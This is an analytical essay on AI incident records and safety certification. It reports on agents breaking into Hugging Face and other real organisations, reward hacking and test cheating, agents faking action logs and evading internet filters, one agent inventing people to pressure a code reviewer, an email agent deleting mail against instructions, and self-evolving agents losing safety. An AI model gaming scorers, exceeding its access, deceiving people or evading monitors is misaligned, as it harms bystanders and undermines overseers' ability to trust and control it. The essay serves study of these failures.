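These laws mainly provide the first step of the aviation system. None of them creates an independent body like the NTSB to investigate AI accidents and publish their causes. EU authorities will be able to order a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous high-risk system, which is the closest equivalent to an airworthiness directive. But regulators can act only on problems that someone has found. Williams and Scurrell cite research showing that 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan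 for monitoring after release.

### From sexualised images to a European ban

People were using AI to make fake nude pictures of real children and adults well before most lawmakers responded. After the Almendralejo case in 2023, a 15-year-old girl in Texas found that a classmate had used a clothes-removal app on photos from her private Instagram account. Reuel recounts that the girl and her family campaigned for stronger protection and that members of Congress introduced several bills. By 2026 the AI Incident Database listed cases under the resulting federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent.

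The law punishes the person who publishes an image, but the companies that make the tools can act earlier. Jiao and colleagues found that malicious use was the main failure in only 100 of the 447 incidents involving the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. They want image generators to verify consent before depicting a real person, because the girls in Almendralejo had never used the app, so controls on their own accounts could not have protected them.

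In January 2026, users of the social network X reportedly got its chatbot, Grok, to sexualise pictures of a woman after she was killed in Minneapolis. There were many similar reports about Grok that winter. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, without a ban on AI tools for making such images. Lawmakers added one in 2026, and from 2 December that year the amended Act bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

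The order of events suggests that public anger about Grok helped to produce the ban, although campaigners had wanted one for years. If so, this is a case of recorded harm leading to a binding rule. But it involved misuse, with clear victims and almost no one willing to defend the product, so it may not be a good guide to how lawmakers would respond to an accident such as a biased medical score. The ban will start to apply more than three years after the Almendralejo incident, and nobody can yet tell whether it will reduce the number of images.

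### From agent break-ins to training pauses

The companies responded much faster to the agent incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in mid-July, and OpenAI identified them as the likely source on 20 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

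Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These responses interrupted work the companies wanted to do, so they are better evidence of correction than a promise to do more research. They were also voluntary. The research group METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, but no law gave it the NTSB's power to demand evidence.

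OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

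If the September incident had a different cause from the break-in, the first fix may have worked as intended but been too narrow. Or OpenAI may have restarted training before it understood the original problem. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the company decides what to investigate and how much to publish.

OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI has also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September could help to judge whether new safeguards work, but unlike an aviation regulator, they would have no legal power to keep a model out of use.

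## Do failures of today's systems foretell worse ones?

In August 2026 OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot". The phrase implies that a worse failure of the same kind could follow. That idea combines three claims. The first is that the mechanism behind today's failures will recur in more capable systems. The second is that it will do more harm there. The third is that fixes for today's failures will also work on those systems, as Amodei and colleagues hoped in 2016.

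Any of these could be true without the others. For example, colds come back every winter without getting worse, while some infections get worse because drugs that used to work on them no longer do.

### From a boat race to language models that cheat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent was meant to finish the race as fast as possible, but it also earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

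Designers add small rewards like these because an agent that gets nothing until the finish line learns slowly. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position $s$ on the course a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered so far, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ by the difference:

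$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A boat that circles back to its starting point loses as much reward as it gained, but with a fixed reward per block, its total reward grows with every lap.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) begins with the same boat example and offers a more general definition that isn't limited to simple systems. A proxy reward can be a good guide to the true objective within some ordinary range of behaviour, and reward hacking happens when pursuing the proxy takes the system outside that range and makes it worse at the true objective.

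Recent language models sometimes cheat on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which ask a model to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. Every model tested tried this at least some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. AISI used another language model to find the cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

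OpenAI also found cheating during training. It asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and earned a high reward, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely. The boat-racing agent made the same kind of mistake, but this agent was much more capable.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment that connects cheating with other misbehaviour. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other tests, for example by sabotaging code for a safety research project. If this happens in ordinary training, reward hacking is a bigger problem than the boat example suggested, because the boat learned to circle and nothing else.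 But the researchers had supplied the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop this behaviour by itself.

The evidence that reward hacking recurs is therefore strong. It is less clear that reward hacking explains the break-ins of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

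The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to find a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

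Surprisingly, their main conclusion about motive was that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag within hours of setting up the board. But from the published ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would help them fool this check.

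OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting its flag, so it gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions online, but also describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the right flag. No account of the incident reports malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

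The lack of malice isn't very reassuring, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to Wijk and his co-authors, these agents joined because they thought the board's research on cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and another argued against emailing a dataset's owner under false pretences.

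This evidence about motive is fairly good, since it comes from about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

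### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application.

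Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, which stopped when it worked out that its target was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and never stopped for that reason.

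AISI had a similar problem in the same month, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. It ran a test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing the code, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It concluded that the agent did this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suits a system that fulfills a request in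 a way the person would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

The three cases don't all have the same cause. The attack on Hugging Face looks like reward hacking, but unlike the boat, which did score more by circling, the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined. Correcting the real scorer may not correct a model's false assumptions about it.

The cases at Anthropic and AISI look more like the box-moving robot that knocks over a vase. The agents were working on their assigned tasks, and their instructions included nothing to protect bystanders. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. So two of the problems in the 2016 paper have recurred in much more capable systems, although not every incident is reward hacking.

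### Does the harm grow with capability?

It helps to separate how often a system misbehaves from how much damage it does. If people run a system $n$ times, it misbehaves in a share $p$ of those runs, and each such run does $s$ units of harm on average, then the total harm is

$$H = n \times p \times s.$$

AISI's study of cheating, which is about $p$, found no clear trend between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. AISI thinks the rate depends a lot on how the developer trained the model. The result counts against the simple prediction that more capable systems will cheat more, at least on this set of tests.

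But $s$ can grow while $p$ stays the same. The boat-racing agent did no damage because it could only steer a boat in a game. AISI warns that a more capable model might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging when they succeed.

OpenAI saw something like this within a single training run. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, though, so the rise may have come from those rewards rather than from greater ability.

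The other complication is that developers gave their systems far more access between 2016 and 2026, including to software tools and sometimes the internet. Anthropic's models broke in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, so the accidental internet connection probably mattered more than their skill. OpenAI's agents, however, found previously unknown flaws, which does take skill. They also worked together, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have.

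A single failure can now do much more harm than it could in 2016, partly because AI systems are more capable, though no one knows how much of the increase is due to capability. To find out, someone would have to give older and newer models the same task and access in a sealed environment and compare how far each one gets.

### Harm during tests and harm in use

The AI Incident Database labels the boat race "post-deployment", although the agent was an experiment at OpenAI. Anyone who relied on that label would count a failed experiment as a failure of a deployed system.

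The break-ins of 2026 also happened during tests, but the victims had nothing to do with the tests, so the break-ins belong in any record of harm. They are much weaker evidence about the products that people use, because the testers had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

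A low rate of misbehavior can still produce many incidents if there are enough runs. If agents misbehave in 1% of 10,000 test runs, there are 100 incidents. At a rate 100 times lower, a product with 10 million runs would have 1,000. The true number is probably much smaller, since few customers ask for anything like ExploitGym and products have further filters. But a rate 100 times lower isn't enough to dismiss the problem in a product used on that scale.

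The incidents also weaken an assumption behind a lot of safety policy, that harm begins when a company releases a product. AISI now thinks capable agents may also cause harm in research settings by exceeding their authority. If so, testing a model before release could itself hurt somebody.

### Do fixes carry over?

The designers of the boat race gave too much reward for partial progress, a problem that has an exact mathematical fix. That fix wouldn't have helped with the agent that copied the hidden software, because that agent was rewarded for finished work that looked exactly right.

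Laidlaw's more general remedy lets a system pursue the proxy reward but keeps it close to a reference behaviour. It did better than existing methods in realistic simulations, but it requires a reference that covers the situation. An agent given an impossible task, for example, should say so and stop, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. The company is now adding training that rewards them for recognising a broken task.

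Patching individual holes worked badly. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal service they used for installing software. It cut off their access, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents running the same model had found a different way onto the internet and set up a new message board. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but the hacks it hasn't yet observed matter most for this question.

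Monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI tries to catch misbehaviour by using software to check an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It wasn't doing this during the ExploitGym tests. When it later ran its current monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The problem was then mainly that the tests weren't monitored. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, so the test was easier than a real one.

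AISI is less optimistic about the same method. In its study, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

These results are compatible. OpenAI's agents described what they were doing very explicitly in their reasoning, and a monitor that reads reasoning works well on a model like that. It could fail on the next model because that model writes down less of its reasoning, even if the model isn't deceptive. A company that switched to such a model and kept the old monitor would have the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger warned about.

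The most encouraging evidence about safety training is that, in three incidents at Anthropic, the newer models behaved better. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, kept attacking a company it had identified as real. Mythos 5 found signs that it was on the real internet but explained them away. The newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents with different circumstances, not a controlled comparison. We'd expect this order if Anthropic's training were improving, but a random order would also match it one time in six.

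The November 2025 experiment is less encouraging, because after ordinary safety training, the model that had learned to cheat behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A fix that had worked for chatbots thus failed for a newer use of the same technology. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

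AISI's experience shows how a judgement about an old model can go out of date. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement soon enough. It also hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed to be told to leave real people alone.

The evidence that fixes carry over to later systems is the weakest of the three. Some methods may last, especially those that limit what an agent can access, regardless of what it intends. But in these cases, no one tested a fix that worked on one generation, unchanged, on the next.

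### Broken tests and human error

Some people would say that the record of 2026 mostly reflects bad tests. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

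Staff made mistakes too. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. At AISI, an error in the instructions led agents in some runs to think they could only succeed by going beyond the task.

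This explains a lot about when the agents misbehaved but less about what they did. A person who gets an impossible exam question will usually leave it blank, and very few would break into another company's computers to learn how the examiner marks. AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

People will also keep making mistakes. Customers will give agents impossible tasks and broken tools, and some will forget to mention a limit that seems obvious to them. A safe system has to cope with these ordinary mistakes. If the same misconfigured test did no damage with the models of 2024 but led to three break-ins with those of 2026, the change in the models explains the difference.

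### Which cases become public

A better objection is that the reported failures are a selected sample, since nobody publishes a report about an agent that gave up on an impossible task. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that disclosures from two companies in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. The two disclosures also weren't independent, because Anthropic looked for break-ins in response to OpenAI's report of one.

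Anthropic's figures help here because they include the uneventful runs. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but the tests were supposed to have no internet access at all. The figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 10 runs in 122, because those runs all came from one exercise with open internet access. Selection can also make break-ins seem rarer than they are, because unnoticed ones may go unreported. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

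Selection also affects what looks like the best evidence that small failures foretell large ones. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two months later agents were using the same kind of notes to organise an attack. We know about the first note because investigators worked backwards from the break-in, and in hindsight it looks like an obvious warning. The millions of runs whose records OpenAI reviewed presumably also contain many odd episodes that led to nothing. To judge how well such signs predict disasters, we would need to know how often they appear without one following.

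### Failures that give no warning

The remaining objection to extrapolating from today's failures is that a very capable system might fail in a way that small failures never reveal. This objection is not reassuring, and the people who worry most about catastrophe often make it, following Yudkowsky's story of a machine that pleases people until it is strong enough not to need them.

The 2026 evidence bears on this question a little. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and his colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% faked some entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. A system that secretly tried to fool its human overseers would be more dangerous and leave less evidence. The investigators say they can't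 rule out having missed more sophisticated fakery.

So far, though, similar but smaller failures have preceded the large ones. The message board appeared in training before it appeared in the attack, and models had already been cheating on tests for more than a year. Small failures are therefore worth studying, since ignoring them would have been a mistake in the only cases we can check, but the next serious failure may still come without warning.

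### Evidence that would change the answer

The case for expecting today's failures to get worse would weaken if new models almost never cheated on impossible tasks, provided that testers had a way to check that the models weren't just hiding it better. It would also weaken if several generations of models, given the same access, did no more damage than their predecessors. A monitor or training method that worked unchanged on two or three new generations would be good evidence that fixes carry over.

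People who blame the tests for these failures should change their minds if agents keep breaking into systems that are off limits when their tasks are solvable and their instructions are clear. Similar break-ins by ordinary products with all their safeguards on would be even stronger evidence that the tests are not to blame.

A small number of clean runs can't rule out rare failures. If a system has no incidents in $n$ independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that its true incident rate is below $3/n$. After 122 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Ruling out a rate as low as Anthropic's one in 23,500 would take about 70,000 clean runs under the same conditions.

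Investigations of individual incidents can also help if they examine causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. An investigator with access to the training records could remove the suspected cause, retrain a smaller model and see whether the behaviour returns, which would mean the developer had fixed the wrong thing.

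## Can a system be declared safe at deployment if its behaviour keeps changing?

The rule that $n$ clean runs put a failure rate below about $3/n$ assumes that every run tests the same system. Suppose a company tests an agent 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. So the company can be about 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, but only for the version it tested and in conditions like those of the test.

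Now suppose the agent rewrites some of its own instructions while customers use it, and that its failure rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten revisions. After $k$ revisions the rate is

$$0.1\% \times 2^{k/10},$$

which comes to 3.2% after fifty. The company did nothing wrong in its test, but its customers now have an agent that fails 32 times as often. The doubling is invented for illustration, and revisions might just as well make an agent safer. The 3,000 runs can't settle which will happen, because none of them involved a revised agent.

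The company can call the agent safe for a year of use only if it has reason to think that what it learned about the first version will hold for later ones. Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can settle this once and for all at deployment if the system is open-ended. They base this on Edward Hughes and colleagues' formal definition of open-endedness.

### An observer who stops learning

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system. The system makes a series of products, such as designs, programs or new versions of itself. The observer's error in predicting product $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

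Novelty means that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If an observer stops learning at any point, then for every product that comes after that point, some even later product will be harder for the observer to predict.

Learnability means that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

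For any given product, an observer who has seen more of the history leading up to it makes a better prediction.

Suppose a program designs one aircraft a month and engineers try to predict each design, where an error of 0 is a perfect prediction. An engineer who stopped following the program in January might have an error of 2 for February's design, 5 for June's and 9 for December's. A colleague who followed it until November might have an error of 4 for December's. The first engineer's rising errors show novelty, and the colleague's smaller error for December shows learnability. The colleague's error of 4 is still higher than the first engineer's 2 for February, which was also a prediction one month ahead, so even people who keep up may find the designs harder to predict over time.

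Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse would learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and that a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. A developer and a regulator could likewise disagree about how predictable the same system is. The observer also chooses which features to predict. An engineer who tries to predict wing shape may be surprised every month, even if all the aircraft fly safely.

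The definition covers an unlimited future, but real systems don't run forever. Hughes and his co-authors allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned to do tasks in a simulated 3D world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. The developer of such a system could wait for its novelty to level off and then test something much closer to a fixed product.

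### From prediction error to risk

Sheth and colleagues add harm to this picture. They write $A_{t'}$ for a future product, $h(A_{t'})$ for the harm it does, which is never below zero, and $M_t$ for what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is then

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

which is the average harm the observer expects from the product, given what they know at time $t$. The product is acceptably safe if this is no higher than a threshold, $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails, on their account, when

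$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

That is, one future product looks safe enough, while a later one looks too risky.

Open-endedness doesn't guarantee that a system will ever cause harm. A program could compose increasingly strange melodies for a century, surprising musicians and teaching them something each time, without hurting anyone. Sheth and her co-authors set out a parallel condition for alignment and concede that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some notion of human values. The same must be true of their safety condition, since the definition of open-endedness doesn't include harm.

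A system can also become unsafe by changing in predictable ways. For example, a customer service agent might give refunds to an extra 1% of callers every week. Anyone who had watched it for a month could predict the next month fairly well, but it would still eventually give away far too much money.

The failure condition has another problem, which is that it judges both products from the same moment. Suppose an inspector in March expects April's aircraft designs to be safe enough and December's to be too risky. The inspector hasn't made a mistake, and already knows that the certificate should run out before December. So the formula describes a certificate of limited reach, like a medicine with an expiry date. People are more worried about a surprise, in which the inspector approves December's design in March and later learns that this was wrong:

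$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ but } \ R_s(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon \ \text{ for some } s>t.$$

If the inspector's probabilities are accurate and the inspector forgets nothing, today's estimate is the average of the estimates the inspector might hold at a given later date. Harm can't be negative, so if that average is low, high estimates must be unlikely. The chance that the estimate will be above the threshold on that date is at most $R_t(A_{t^*})/\epsilon$. If the March estimate is a tenth of the threshold, for example, the inspector should have to withdraw the approval no more than 10% of the time.

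Frequent surprises would therefore mean that the inspector was overconfident in March. An inspector who admits how little they know about December will estimate a higher risk and issue a certificate that expires sooner. Part of the argument still holds, because novelty is a good reason to be unsure about distant products. But how soon the certificate should expire depends on how quickly real systems become dangerous, if they do, and we can't learn that from the definition.

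### Agents that got worse while improving

Some evidence comes from agents that researchers allowed to improve themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that change their underlying model, memory, tools or workflow (the steps they follow to do a task). Developers of such agents usually try to maximise performance over a series of tasks, and the study measured how the agents' safety changed as they evolved.

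The table gives their results for two agents on a set of requests for harmful code. "Fix" means a short added instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories only as references.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
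| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first agent had spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and written down strategies that worked. Its language model did not change, so the notes alone made the difference. The second had spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to solve programming puzzles, and settled on the seemingly harmless method of making three attempts and combining them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, so when someone asked for malicious code, it could select a working version over a harmless imitation.

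Harmful requests succeeded about 34 times as often after the first agent's three rounds, a much faster increase than a doubling every ten revisions. The comparison is rough because most customers don't send deliberately harmful requests like these.

Safety sometimes declined gradually and sometimes suddenly. When Shao and colleagues had two models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten, the models' safety drifted downwards. They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Anyone who certified the agent at round 50 would have seen no sign of trouble. Ten test requests are too few to measure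 the change precisely, but the cause is clear from the logs.

In another experiment, researchers gave seven language models invented histories of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance. On average, the models acted against the interests of a user or another affected party in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the histories. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how models respond to a misleading history and is little evidence of how often they would acquire one.

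The tool results partly reflect ordinary careless programming. Eight models each made a tool for one task and then faced a similar task in which security mattered. They handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Depending on the model, the tool had been faulty from the start in 24% to 48% of cases, and a single inspection could have caught that. But some tools were good enough for their first task and unsafe in the next. One agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

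These agents had ordinary goals, such as writing better code, and most were probably nowhere near open-ended in the formal sense. They still lost some of the safety their developers had built in. This is stronger practical support for Sheth and her co-authors' position than their formal argument, since it suggests that certificates can go out of date long before anyone deploys a fully open-ended system.

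### A self-improving system in a sandbox

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that is closer to an open-ended system. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks an agent from the archive and has it rewrite part of its own code. It then tests the result on programming tasks and keeps any new agent that can still edit code. Early agents that score badly can stay in the archive, because a change that looks useless sometimes leads to a much better one later. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in one test, compared with 20% for the original.

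Zhang and her colleagues ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limited what the agents could affect. They set strict time limits and monitored the code changes. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

This is mildly encouraging, but the finding comes from the system's developers, and their main tests measured coding. Monitoring the code would probably reveal an agent that tried to attack its sandbox, but might miss a gradual loss of willingness to refuse harmful requests, which in the other study came from an innocent-looking change of workflow. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, the loop could make misalignment worse over successive generations.

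### The OpenClaw incidents

Two incidents with the agent software OpenClaw come closest to evidence from real use. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used an OpenClaw agent to manage her email. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A screenshot shows the agent continuing to run commands while she asked what it was doing. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

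Yue came to trust the agent because it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

Sheth and colleagues, citing a newspaper report, say that the agent's working memory filled up and the software discarded the instruction while shortening its record of the conversation. The OECD's AI-generated summary instead says that the agent ignored the instruction. An agent that ignores an instruction it still has needs different training, but if the software discards the instruction, it needs to be stored somewhere safer.

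If the memory explanation is right, the agent forgot something during a long job, which a system with frozen parameters and unchanging code could also do. The case then looks more like a robustness problem than an example of an agent evolving, since tests on a trial inbox didn't show how the agent would behave on a real one. It is good evidence that a clean record can mislead and that an agent can be hard to stop, but weak evidence about open-endedness.

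The other incident, in which a nightly job reportedly added instructions to an agent's own configuration file, fits the argument better but has a weaker source. Sheth and her co-authors took the report from a post by CrewClaw, a vendor of OpenClaw agents, and they don't mention any resulting harm. They also say people can now install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking. If so, better-documented cases will probably follow.

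### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators already oversee products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan with its product. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided its accuracy on a fixed test stays above a stated level.

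The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. These rules will matter in practice once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply. An ordinary email assistant would probably fall under neither the American rule nor this one.

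Both rules work well if someone can describe the change beforehand. A hospital can describe a new scanner, but nobody can list in advance what a system will invent when it was built to invent things people hadn't thought of. A company could try to get around this by asking for permission to make any change that passes a fixed set of tests. The approval would then be only as reliable as the tests. The workflow in Shao's experiment would have passed a test of coding ability, since the researchers chose it for its high score on one.

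A narrow plan is therefore safer but may exclude the discoveries that made the system worth building, while a very broad plan leaves most of the judgement to the company. A regulator can probably find a reasonable middle for a partly adaptive product, such as diagnostic software that learns from each hospital's scans, but it is hard to see one for a fully open-ended system.

### Testing every new version

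The strictest way to check changes would be to prove that each one is beneficial before making it. The original Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would work this way. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so their version runs tests instead.

Unlike a plan, testing can catch changes that nobody foresaw. The number of runs needed depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to detect. Repeating the 3,000 runs for each of fifty revisions takes 150,000 runs. But if the failure rate has risen to 3.2%, 93 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A company could run a short test after every revision to catch large increases in the failure rate, and run the full test after every tenth.

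Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. Suppose fifty versions each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, which the company considers just too high, and it releases any version that completes 3,000 clean runs. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

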